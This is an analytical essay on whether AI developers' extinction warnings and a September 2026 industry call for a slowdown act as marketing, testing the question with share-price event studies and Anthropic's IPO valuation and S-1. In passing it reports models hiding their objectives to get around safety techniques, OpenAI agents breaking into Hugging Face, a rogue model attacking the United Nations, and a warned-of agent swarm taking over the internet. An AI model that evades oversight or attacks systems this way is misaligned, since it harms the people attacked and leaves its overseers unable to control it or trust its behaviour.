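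The evidence comes from Europe, where in 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, a law the industry disliked. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement, then praised American companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. The sequence is suggestive, but like the 17 days, it shows only that one event followed another. Companies could also fight the law more directly, as Altman had done when he warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if the rules became too burdensome.

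Lawmakers can also take the warnings at face value, as California's legislators did in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI harms that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed. If the companies had been using fear to keep regulators away, it had stopped working. Altman doesn't seem to have been trying to frighten lawmakers when he testified to Congress in 2023. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, he listed privacy, disinformation and other concerns but left out the threat to humanity's existence.

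David Sacks shares Huang's worry about startups, and has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Ingram's *Anthropic's new Mythos model*. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei angrily denied wanting to control the industry. Anthropic's position on SB 53, a later California safety law, supports his denial. Anthropic backed the law only after it exempted all but the biggest AI labs, according to 404 Media, and a company trying to burden startups would have wanted that exemption removed. But the exemption doesn't help Meta or Google, so a big developer that already spends heavily on safety could still gain from a law that made its largest rivals do the same.

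Jensen Huang made a simpler complaint at a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026, two days after Coxon's resignation. He said people were talking about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, in remarks quoted in Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. He was partly right about the products. On October 6, Anthropic expanded its program for selling advanced security abilities to approved professionals. But people were also talking about cybersecurity because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Sean O'Kane, another TechCrunch editor, thought such incidents made companies look as if they were losing track of their models, which is unlikely to be good marketing.

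Huang's remark concerned cyberattacks, and he has separately dismissed talk of human extinction as "complete nonsense". The remark also fits poorly with his complaint in January that alarm was scaring investors away, because fear that increases orders for security software should appeal to investors, at least those who own the companies selling it.

### One message, two audiences

Huang's two complaints could both be right if investors mainly hear that AI is powerful and voters that it is dangerous. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive quoted by Axios, described the gloomy talk as "part fundraising", part self-justification and probably a little ego.

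Warnings that put off the public might still be worthwhile for a company like Anthropic. By February 2026 more than 500 customers were each paying it over $1 million a year, and eight of the ten largest American companies used Claude. A business that depends on a few hundred corporate buyers can survive being disliked by millions of people who would never have bought much from it, while one that depends on consumer subscriptions or advertising has more to lose. That would help explain why Anthropic's leaders raise extreme risks so often and Meta's so rarely. It doesn't explain why the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon, which sell cloud computing to businesses worldwide, have shown no interest in talking about extinction.

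If the warnings were meant for investors, publishing them was also an odd choice, because an executive could deliver them in a private meeting without alarming voters. A public essay reaches everyone, including senators. After Coxon's post, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, described a "blind race to build a death machine first", and the labs were "in full panic" about public opinion, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The labs would presumably have been calmer if they had carefully calculated the effect on each audience.

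Amodei denies that the warnings did the damage. In August he wrote that the public's negative view of AI came mainly from decades of distrust in companies and governments, and that a "glitzy marketing campaign" could not repair it (Fortune, 2026). He also said his message was about equally balanced between risks and benefits, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist*. He has an obvious interest in blaming older distrust, but if he is right, the public was already hostile and the warnings harmed developers less than Sacks and Huang suppose.

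### Do developers behave as if warnings pay?

AI executives have mostly warned less when they needed money, which is the opposite of what we would expect if warnings helped them raise it. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (Lovely, 2024) traces how Altman went from calling AI the greatest threat to humanity in 2015 to saying in November 2023, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." An essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction. Amodei's October 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", described how well things could go, and it came out while Anthropic was seeking money. Fortune (2026) noted that both men softened their predictions about lost jobs in the summer of 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to go public. Amodei's call for a slowdown that September is an exception, though it followed a resignation whose timing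 he didn't choose.

If warnings about AI catastrophe were good marketing, we should also expect rival companies to copy them. Lovely reviewed statements by the heads of the largest technology companies and found that Musk was the only one still in charge who had explicitly called AI a threat to human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Huang compared the technology to a microwave oven. The most telling example is Mark Zuckerberg, who invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, according to a book by the reporter Cade Metz that Lovely cites. Zuckerberg worried that lawmakers would come to believe companies like Facebook would harm the world. He evidently thought such talk was bad for business, and he said so in private, when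 he wasn't trying to improve his public image.

Lovely's survey is strong evidence against the idea that the whole industry profits from doomsday fears, but weaker evidence about newcomers. Microsoft and Amazon had huge profits to invest and established businesses to protect from regulators. A young company with neither had to persuade investors to give it billions of dollars to compete with them, and describing AI as the most dangerous technology in history may have helped. Lovely allows for this, writing that if AI companies ever needed doomsday fears to attract investors and engineers, "they definitely don't anymore". The marketing argument may therefore fit OpenAI in its early years better than Anthropic in 2026, which can show investors $14 billion of annual revenue.

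The copying that did happen involved precautions. OpenAI reported that after its staged release of GPT-2, the AI company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also adopted staged releases. OpenAI later restricted its security model, as Anthropic had done. Neither case shows rivals rushing to talk about extinction.

Finally, if warnings are good marketing, a developer's value or sales should rise more after a warning than they would have without it. The Mythos announcement can't settle this because it combined a warning with a large jump in ability. Coxon's resignation is a better test, since he was leaving the company and had nothing to demonstrate. Two days later, Peck (2026) reported in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* that the potential for apocalypse was "surprisingly bullish". But Anthropic was still private, so there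 was no share price to check.

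## What happened to share prices when AI chiefs called for a slowdown?

Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown came less than a week apart in September 2026. Coxon only warned, while Amodei asked developers to change what they were doing, so we can roughly compare how investors react to a warning and to a call for change. Anthropic and OpenAI were still private, but investors could trade shares in Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX, the chipmakers and SoftBank, one of OpenAI's biggest investors.

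### The week of the resignation

Coxon resigned around Tuesday, September 8. On Wednesday the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.39%, and the Nasdaq Composite, which is weighted toward technology, fell 0.64%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.4% as Tech Leads a Broad Market Retreat* (2026) attributed the losses to the growing chance that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise interest rates that month. The S&P 500 fell about 0.7% more on Thursday, then rose 0.86% on Friday, according to *Market Bullets* (2026). It ended the week 0.2% below Tuesday's close.

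By then Hubinger had also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios. The broad indexes showed little sign that investors cared, which fits what Peck wrote that week about investors not worrying about doom.

Nvidia's shares did worse than the indexes. *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that they had lost 8.38% in a week by the morning of Monday, September 14. A little over 3 points of that loss came on Monday, so Nvidia had already fallen about 5% before anyone could trade on the slowdown call. Meta had gained more than 5% over the same days. So investors were already moving from the biggest seller of AI chips to one of its customers during the week of the warning.

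The warning may have contributed to the drop, but there are more ordinary explanations. Choe (2026) noted in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* that AI shares had been under pressure for a while because investors feared their prices had risen too far. Expensive shares also tend to fall most when investors expect higher interest rates.

### A weekend of announcements

Amodei published his essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on Saturday, September 12. He wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable. Sunil (2026), in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*, summarized the plan as independent monitoring of models during development, industry-wide regulation and, eventually, global regulation. Altman agreed and promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Musk posted "Dario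 is right".

The promise was vaguer than the headlines suggested. Altman soon added that "pacing" did not mean "stopping", and Tiarsmith noted that no company had announced any change to its development plans. Amodei acknowledged in a CBS interview on Sunday that China might not join in. A compulsory slowdown in the United States would have needed Trump's support, but he wrote that the only guardrail AI required was a strong and smart president.

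Amodei also warned that within six to twelve months AI could direct a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet. APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) reported that he thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

Altman separately told Fortune, in an interview also published on Saturday, that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of "everything happening with safety". By Monday morning, investors had to consider a call for a slowdown, a warning that gave a date, and the postponement of one of the largest share sales ever planned.

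### Monday, September 14

In Asia, where markets opened first, South Korea's Kospi fell 3.3%, mainly because shares in the memory chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix fell. In Europe, ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, fell 6%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The closing figures for American chipmakers come from the Korean news site iNews24's *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락* (2026).

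| Share or index | Change on September 14 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.48% | iNews24 |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.56% | iNews24 |
| PHLX index of chip shares | −5.86% | iNews24 |
| Nvidia | −3.36% | iNews24 |
| AMD | −4.40% | iNews24 |
| Broadcom | −4.77% | iNews24 |
| Intel | −5.59% | iNews24 |
| Marvell | −7.32% | iNews24 |
| SpaceX | −2% | Choe |
| SoftBank, in Tokyo | −10.7% | Choe |
| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Okta (cybersecurity) | +12% to +14% | APA |

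Several of the companies that buy the chips went up. During the morning, Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon fell about 1.6%, according to Roytburg's *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). The gains at Alphabet and Meta probably lasted until the close, because the S&P's communication services sector, in which they are the largest companies, ended the day 2.79% higher, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Roytburg also reported that "neoclouds", companies that, like CoreWeave, rent out computing power for AI, came under pressure along with the chipmakers.

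More shares in the S&P rose than fell that day. The losses were concentrated among suppliers. Of the developers with public shares, Alphabet and Meta rose, and SpaceX, which earns part of its revenue from AI, fell far less than most chipmakers.

SoftBank's 10.7% fall looks like the best evidence of harm to a developer, since its shares were one of the few ways for the public to bet on OpenAI. But Choe pointed out that Altman's decision to delay the IPO also postponed a potentially large inflow of cash for SoftBank. Investors learned of the delay and the slowdown call over the same weekend, so we can't tell how much of the fall each caused. Alarm may also have harmed the companies through the delay itself, because Altman gave safety as his reason.

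### Why suppliers fell while their customers rose

Gil Luria, who leads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a real slowdown would hurt companies like Nvidia and CoreWeave far more than the cloud companies that buy from them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google would have to keep building data centers if AI kept improving exponentially. If progress slowed, he said, "They'll just all stop building data centers and just digest what they have." Amazon did something similar with its warehouses after the pandemic. It built fewer, and its cash flow surged as it filled the ones it had.

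Suppose a cloud company brings in $100 billion in cash each year and spends $80 billion of it on new data centers, leaving $20 billion for shareholders. If it halves that spending, shareholders are left with $60 billion, three times as much, while its data center suppliers lose half their orders from it. The cloud company may grow more slowly later, but investors who already doubted that the new data centers would earn back their cost might welcome the trade-off.

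Luria's argument doesn't extend easily to Anthropic. Alphabet and Microsoft have large businesses that would keep earning money if AI stopped improving, and they can choose how much to build. Anthropic depends on selling its latest models and had promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, some of it regardless of demand. If progress slowed, it would release new models less often but still owe much of that money. So the rise in Alphabet's shares is weak evidence of how the call affected Anthropic, whose chief executive made it.

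The technology analyst Dan Ives doubted that spending was in danger. He wrote on Monday that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up. He also pointed out that China was not slowing, and that the Chinese developer Z.AI had raised another $5 billion over the weekend. The chance to catch up would explain Meta's gain without any cut in construction. It would also mean that the investors who sold chip shares had misjudged the situation, because the companies catching up would need chips too.

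Luria's explanation concerned what would happen if the companies slowed down, and he didn't think they had started to. He said a slowdown would work only if everybody agreed to it, and that sort of agreement soon brought the companies an antitrust suit. He also said they had not announced any moratorium on training. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he said.

Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, also expected no massive slowdown, since the leading labs had just committed to large new infrastructure projects. But he called the debate a significant new risk for chipmakers, according to APA, because they could meet investors' expectations only if the construction boom went very well. When investors have priced in a nearly perfect future, even a small chance of a slowdown can noticeably lower a company's share price.

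Cybersecurity shares rose more than any other group reported that day. APA attributed this to worries about the pace of AI, and a company that fears a swarm of hacking agents has reason to spend more on defense. Or investors may have feared that AI would replace existing security software, and thought a slowdown would give the software's makers more time. In the first case, investors would have been responding to Amodei's warning, and in the second, to the call for a slowdown.

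### How unusual was Nvidia's fall?

An event study of Nvidia starts from its abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (β × market return)

Beta (β) is the percentage by which a share usually moves when the market moves 1%. This calculation assumes a β of 1.7, a plausible figure for a large chipmaker but not an estimate from Nvidia's trading in 2026. The S&P fell 0.48%, so Nvidia's expected return was 1.7 × −0.48%, or −0.82%. Its actual return was −3.36%, so its abnormal return was −2.54%.

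Whether that fall is large depends on how much Nvidia's return differs from its expected return on ordinary days. If we also assume that its daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the fall was about 1.3 standard deviations. If returns are normally distributed, an abnormal fall at least that large would happen on roughly one trading day in ten. Researchers usually want about 2 standard deviations before they rule out chance.

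The choice of β makes little difference, because the market hardly moved. A β of 1 gives an abnormal return of −2.9%, and a β of 2.5 gives −2.2%. The usual daily variation matters much more. The fall would pass the researchers' test only if that variation were 1.3 points or less, which would be low for a share as volatile as Nvidia.

This method may also understate the effect, because Nvidia is a large part of the S&P and pulled the index down more than any other share that day. If the rest of the market would have been flat without the AI news, the whole 3.36% fall was abnormal. A loss that large is 1.7 standard deviations and should occur about one day in twenty.

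The evidence is stronger for chipmakers as a group. With the same assumed inputs, the PHLX index had an abnormal return of about −5%, or 2.5 standard deviations, which should happen on fewer than one day in a hundred, so something unusual probably happened to chip shares on September 14. But the index's 5.86% loss is a single observation, even though the index includes many companies, because they fell together for the same reasons.

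In the week of Coxon's warning, Nvidia lost about 5% over the four trading days before the weekend. Random daily variation with a standard deviation of 2 points adds up to about 4 points over four days, so the loss was about 1.25 standard deviations, almost exactly as unusual as the fall after the slowdown call. Nvidia's shares alone give no good reason to think that investors reacted more to the call than to the warning.

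### Oil, bonds and the central bank

Investors had other bad news on September 14. Saudi Arabia had shut down a pipeline that let it export oil without using the Strait of Hormuz, and Brent crude rose above $108 a barrel in the morning before settling at $105.68. The yield on 10-year US government bonds touched 5% for the first time since October 2023. Inflation figures released on Friday had been high, and traders saw about a 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates on Wednesday.

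Higher bond yields could account for some of the chipmakers' losses, because they reduce the value of distant profits most. But they should also have hurt Alphabet, Meta and the cybersecurity companies, all of which rose. The oil and bond news can explain why the market as a whole fell, but it explains much less well why chipmakers fell while several of their biggest customers gained.

Over the next two days, the Federal Reserve moved the broad market more than the slowdown call had. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had lost 152 points on Monday. It lost another 328 on Tuesday as oil prices and bond yields rose further (Dittman, 2026, *Dow Loses 328 Points While Waiting for the Fed*). After the Fed raised rates on Wednesday, the index lost 631 points, about four times Monday's loss (Dittman, 2026, *Dow Falls 631 Points After Fed Hikes Rates*).

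### The recovery

By Friday, September 18, the Nasdaq was 0.7% higher than before the slowdown call, according to The Brussels Times' *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street* (2026). The Dow, which contains fewer technology companies, lost 1.7% that week, its steepest weekly decline since March. If fear of an AI slowdown had dominated the week, the Nasdaq should have done worse than the Dow.

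On the following Monday the Nasdaq rose another 2.26% to a record close, and the PHLX chip index gained 4.3%. AMD rose about 10% and Intel 12.2%, each about twice its loss on September 14. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026) reported that investors saw signs that AI spending was still growing. But oil had fallen to about $100 a barrel and the 10-year Treasury yield had dropped below 5%, so investors also had less to worry about outside AI.

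The fall in share prices can be understood as the loss an actual slowdown would cause, multiplied by the increase in its probability. If investors believed a slowdown would halve the value of chipmakers, a 5% fall would mean they had raised its probability by 10 percentage points. If they expected chipmakers to lose only a quarter of their value, the increase would be 20 points. Over the following week no company announced a moratorium, Trump remained opposed and spending continued, so investors could reasonably have lowered the probability again. Utility shares also recovered within days after the reactor shutdowns that Rothwell studied.

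The recovery fits Ives's explanation better than Luria's. If investors had simply reversed a bet that cloud companies would save money on construction, Alphabet and Meta should have given up some of their gains. Instead, communication services, the sector that includes both companies, rose 4.16%, more than any other. The comparison is imperfect because Meta's shares jumped 11.4% after Wells Fargo raised its forecast for them, following the launch of Meta's AI assistant, Muse.

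Shares fell again on September 28. *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) linked the fall to the war between the United States and Iran and to a rogue OpenAI model's attack on the United Nations. Any loss from that attack would be due to an accident rather than a warning.

### The larger fall in November

AI shares fell much further in the autumn, and reporters mostly gave reasons other than the call for a slowdown. On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq lost 5.5%, almost ten times its loss on September 14, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors worried about how companies would finance AI projects, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow the construction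 of data centers.

The S&P then gained 2.5% in the week ending November 13, its first weekly gain since October, although big AI companies' shares fell on the Friday, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Street notches winning week after series of turbulent days* (2026). On Monday, November 16, the index dropped 1.92%. International Business Times' *Wall Street's AI Rally Faces New Test as Tech Stocks Tumble* (2026) blamed high bond yields, Chinese restrictions on chips and doubts about demand for AI. Nvidia was also due to publish its first results since Jensen Huang's resignation, and its shares fell 4.12%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026).

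Nvidia lost more on November 16 than on September 14, but most of the November loss came with a fall in the whole market. With the same assumed β of 1.7, Nvidia's expected return in November was −3.3%, which leaves an abnormal return of only −0.9%. That makes the September fall look more specific to AI. But the calculation is less reliable for November because AI companies were causing much of the market's decline.

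AP's *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (2026) reported that the S&P was more than 10% below its October record by November 20, then gained 5.6% the following week, its best week since April 2025. Chip shares had also slumped in July, well before the slowdown call. In CNA's *Wall St ends lower for the day and week* (2026), the market strategist Ryan Detrick said it was as if the market had "chip fatigue". A fall of 5% or 6% in chip shares is therefore less remarkable in 2026 than it would be in a calmer year.

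Reporters explain a day's trading within hours, and their explanations are partly guesswork. Alarm about AI may have contributed to the November losses indirectly, for example by making voters more hostile to data centers. But investors told reporters they were worried mainly about money and politics, and those worries accompanied much larger losses than any warning of extinction had.

### Warnings, calls and the people who make them

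Two events in 2023 offer a further comparison. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

| Date | Main speakers | Message | What share prices did |
|---|---|---|---|
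| March 2023 | Mostly people outside the leading developers, including Musk | Slowdown call | Nvidia ended the month higher than before the letter |
| May 2023 | Heads of developers and prominent scientists | Warning | Nvidia's value passed $1 trillion that day; its shares fell more than 5% the next |
| September 8–11, 2026 | Coxon and Hubinger | Warning | S&P 500 nearly flat; Nvidia down about 5% over the week |
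| September 12–14, 2026 | Heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Slowdown call and a dated warning | Chip index −5.86%; Alphabet and Meta up |

Nvidia's share price in May 2023 is almost no help in judging how investors reacted to the extinction statement. Less than a week before the statement, the company had forecast far higher sales because of demand for AI, and investors were still working out what its shares were worth.

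The March 2023 letter is more informative because it clearly called for a slowdown and investors seem to have ignored it. Most of its signatories had no control over what the leading labs spent, and the labs did not pause. The September 2026 call came from people who decide how many chips to order. A slowdown call may therefore move share prices only when investors think the speaker can carry it out.

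This would also explain why warnings seem to have so little effect on share prices. Amodei, Altman and Musk had been warning of catastrophe for years, so investors learned nothing new from hearing it again. But investors had not heard the heads of rival developers agree in public that they should all slow down. Reporters often missed this difference. The Straits Times, for instance, wrote that "safety warnings" had triggered the sell-off.

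Investors plausibly react differently to warnings than to calls for a slowdown, but the evidence for this comes from one day, Monday, September 14. The call came at the same time as a frightening forecast about the internet and the delay of OpenAI's IPO, and Nvidia's shares had been falling all week. The chipmakers' losses that day are reasonably good evidence that investors briefly feared lower spending on AI hardware. But shares in most publicly traded developers rose, so the losses are poor evidence that the slowdown call harmed developers.

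More events would help, though detecting a small effect would take many of them. With daily variation of 2 points, as assumed for Nvidia, three slowdown calls with an average abnormal return of −2.5% would be enough to rule out chance by the usual standard. If an ordinary warning takes 1% off a share's value, researchers would need about 16 warnings, each on a day with no other important news about the company.

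## What did investors pay for a company that warns of extinction?

Anthropic is the closest thing to a direct test of how investors treat a company that warns of catastrophe. Its leaders give such warnings more often than those of any other big American developer, and it has no advertising or cloud business whose profits could hide the warnings' effect on its price. Investors also agreed on a price for it three times in 2026, twice before Coxon's resignation and once after.

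### From $380 billion to $1.5 trillion

In February, two and a half weeks after Amodei's essay, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. On May 28, they invested another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money, according to Anthropic (2026). Without that money, the valuation was $900 billion, more than twice what it had been 15 weeks earlier.

In the IPO on November 19, investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy 147 million more, which took the total to about $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock at the same price in a private sale. Most of the seven make chips and would lose heavily if AI development slowed, yet they invested two months after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. They also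 had their own reason to keep Anthropic well funded, because it is a large buyer of computing power.

SpaceX had held the IPO record since June, when it raised about $75 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has also called AI a threat to human existence. The two largest IPOs in history therefore came from companies whose chief executives have warned of catastrophe. The warnings didn't stop either company from raising enormous sums, though each might have raised more without them.

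At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. Excluding the money it had just raised, it was worth a little under $1.4 trillion, over 40% more than in May. September's warnings and call for a slowdown, and a sharp fall in AI shares, all happened between those two valuations.

Anthropic's sales had also grown fast. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports revenue of $16.2 billion for the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion for all of 2025. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. The table compares each valuation with annualized revenue at the time.

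| Date | Valuation, including new money | Revenue at an annual pace | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | about $46 billion | 21 |
| November 2026, at the IPO price | about $1.5 trillion | about $67 billion | 22 |

The February revenue figure is Anthropic's own, and the other two multiply a quarter's revenue by four, so the ratios are rough.

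Investors paid about the same for each dollar of revenue in November as in May. That ratio should have fallen if September's warnings had badly frightened them, or risen if the warnings had excited them. But other factors also affected the ratio and could hide a modest effect in either direction. Revenue had more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, and investors usually pay less per dollar of sales when growth slows. But they pay more for shares they can sell on any trading day than for a stake in a private company.

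Before Anthropic's listing, people could bet on the company's value in prediction markets. Mowshowitz noted that the value implied by those bets fell about 4% because of the third-quarter revenue figure, which showed slower growth.

### One closing price, two valuations

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17. ABC News valued the company at $2.01 trillion shortly before noon and about $1.75 trillion at the close. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gave $1.27 trillion for the same close, and *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) rounds that up in its headline.

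The reporters agreed about the price but used different share counts. Dividing each valuation by $97.17 gives about 18 billion shares for ABC News and 13.1 billion for Cameron. Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) calls the larger number "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued. Cameron reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options, which let them buy shares at an average of $2.91, and 1.1 billion other stock awards. These account for 2.9 billion of the 4.9 billion difference. The rest is probably other promised shares, or classes of stock that some data services leave out.

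The larger count is the better guide to the whole company's value, because an employee who can pay $2.91 for a share worth $97 will almost certainly do so. Private funding rounds normally use it too, so the $965 billion valuation in May should be compared with the $1.5 trillion in November. On the smaller count, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the IPO price, or roughly $980 billion without the new money. Comparing that $980 billion with the May valuation would suggest that Anthropic gained almost nothing in six months of alarm, when it actually gained more than 40%.

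Estimates of Anthropic's value conflicted again when its shares fell. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*, reported that the company's value had briefly dropped below $1 trillion on November 24. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, valued it at about $1.5 trillion the same morning. The two estimates used share prices that differed by less than a tenth, and almost all of the gap came from the share count.

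### Two weeks of trading

The shares rose 17% on their first day, while the main American share indexes fell to seven-month lows. Gerry Tsoukalas, who studies AI and management at Oxford, told Cameron that the gain was about average for an American IPO and reflected the banks' skill more than demand for AI. Banks usually set the price a little low so that the first buyers make a profit. Buyers of the 980 million shares in this IPO gained nearly $14 billion in a day.

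On the second day, Anthropic's shares fell with the rest of the sector. CNBC reported a drop of 8.5%, according to *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026), while NBC reported one of more than 11%, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Shares Tank After Huge IPO As the Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains* (2026). The Nasdaq lost over 3% and Nvidia 14%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). On Tuesday, November 24, Anthropic touched $75.61 before closing at $81.91, below its IPO price, according to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026).

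Reuters attributed the slide to the wider technology sell-off, doubts about AI valuations and rising interest rates. Peter Andersen, a fund manager, thought the shares had been overpriced, like those of most new listings. Fiona Cincotta of the brokerage StoneX mentioned a possible slowdown in data center construction, which would limit how fast Anthropic could develop its models, but none of the three brought up extinction.

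The shares then recovered faster than they had fallen. They gained 10.98% on November 27 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026) and 15.86% on November 30 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). The second gain came on the day the index company MSCI was due to add Anthropic to its global indexes. Funds that track an index must then buy the shares, regardless of their managers' views on superintelligence. The research firm Intropic estimated that such funds could buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. The German article *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) expected the shares to rise again when Anthropic joined the Nasdaq 100.

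每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026) reported that the shares rose 8.3% on December 3 to a record close. They closed at about $121, 46% above the IPO price. Investors were weighing alarming news that day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reported that American agencies had just said recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. The record price may mean that investors like evidence of dangerous ability, but it could also reflect relief at the agencies' statement or more buying by index funds. The next morning, the shares reached $124.17 and then dropped to $114.44 within 17 minutes of the opening bell, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

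These swings make Anthropic a poor subject for an event study, at least for now. The shares moved by roughly 8% on a typical day in their first two weeks. If each warning lowered the share price by 1%, researchers would need about 250 warnings to detect the effect at that volatility, compared with 16 for Nvidia.

### What Anthropic told its shareholders

The best-known sentence of the S-1 is more guarded than the headlines about it. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) gives the full wording, in which Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers did not build and run it with appropriate safeguards. In that sentence, Anthropic reports a worry that some people have, makes the danger depend on missing safeguards, and gives no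 probability.

Hubinger had been much blunter in a September post quoted by The State of AI: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." According to Nolan, Amodei puts p(doom) between 10% and 25%.

Anthropic was more specific about losing control of its models. It told investors that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Its models write much of its code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could damage that work or end up "operating outside of our intended controls". The company added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, which might make it harder to measure how well they behave. This can worry even investors who don't believe in extinction, because a company that can't tell whether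 its product works as intended will eventually have unhappy customers.

Anthropic warned about the limits of insurance, and also that its dispute with the Pentagon could damage its reputation however the courts ruled. Nolan counts possible nationalization and the reputation of Amodei, the chief executive, among the risks that stood out. Including Amodei makes sense because much of what the public knows about Anthropic comes from his essays and interviews. If people stopped trusting him, they might also stop believing the company's claims to be careful.

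### Why the disclosure proves little

If a company's S-1 omits a danger that would have mattered to investors and the shares fall, buyers can sue the company, the officers and directors who signed the filing, and the banks that sold the shares. Listing the danger gives the company a defense, but that defense is weaker if the filing describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. That may be why Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

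Anthropic had less choice than most companies about mentioning extinction in its S-1. Its chief executive had publicly put a number on the danger, and any lawyer suing over a filing that ignored it would have quoted that number. A company would have included the sentence whether it sincerely feared extinction or had invented the fear to attract attention, so the sentence is equally weak evidence of candor and of marketing.

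The State of AI argued in September that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss, because discussing it set the company apart from its rivals and carried no legal weight. The S-1 would change that, since directors would have to sign it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" and tried to draft one for the lawyers.

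The law leaves a company free to decide how prominently to mention a danger and in what tone, so the wording tells us more than the presence of the sentence. Mowshowitz thought the filing played the danger down. He pointed out that it raised existential risk in the passive voice, treated most failures of control as ordinary engineering problems, and understated how much the company would be willing to sacrifice for safety. He takes the danger of extinction very seriously, so he was likely to find the treatment too mild. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026), a Bloomberg report, called the risk section "unusually exhaustive", and Nolan called it perhaps the wildest ever. These judgments are compatible because the section is extreme for an S-1 but milder than what Anthropic's staff write online.

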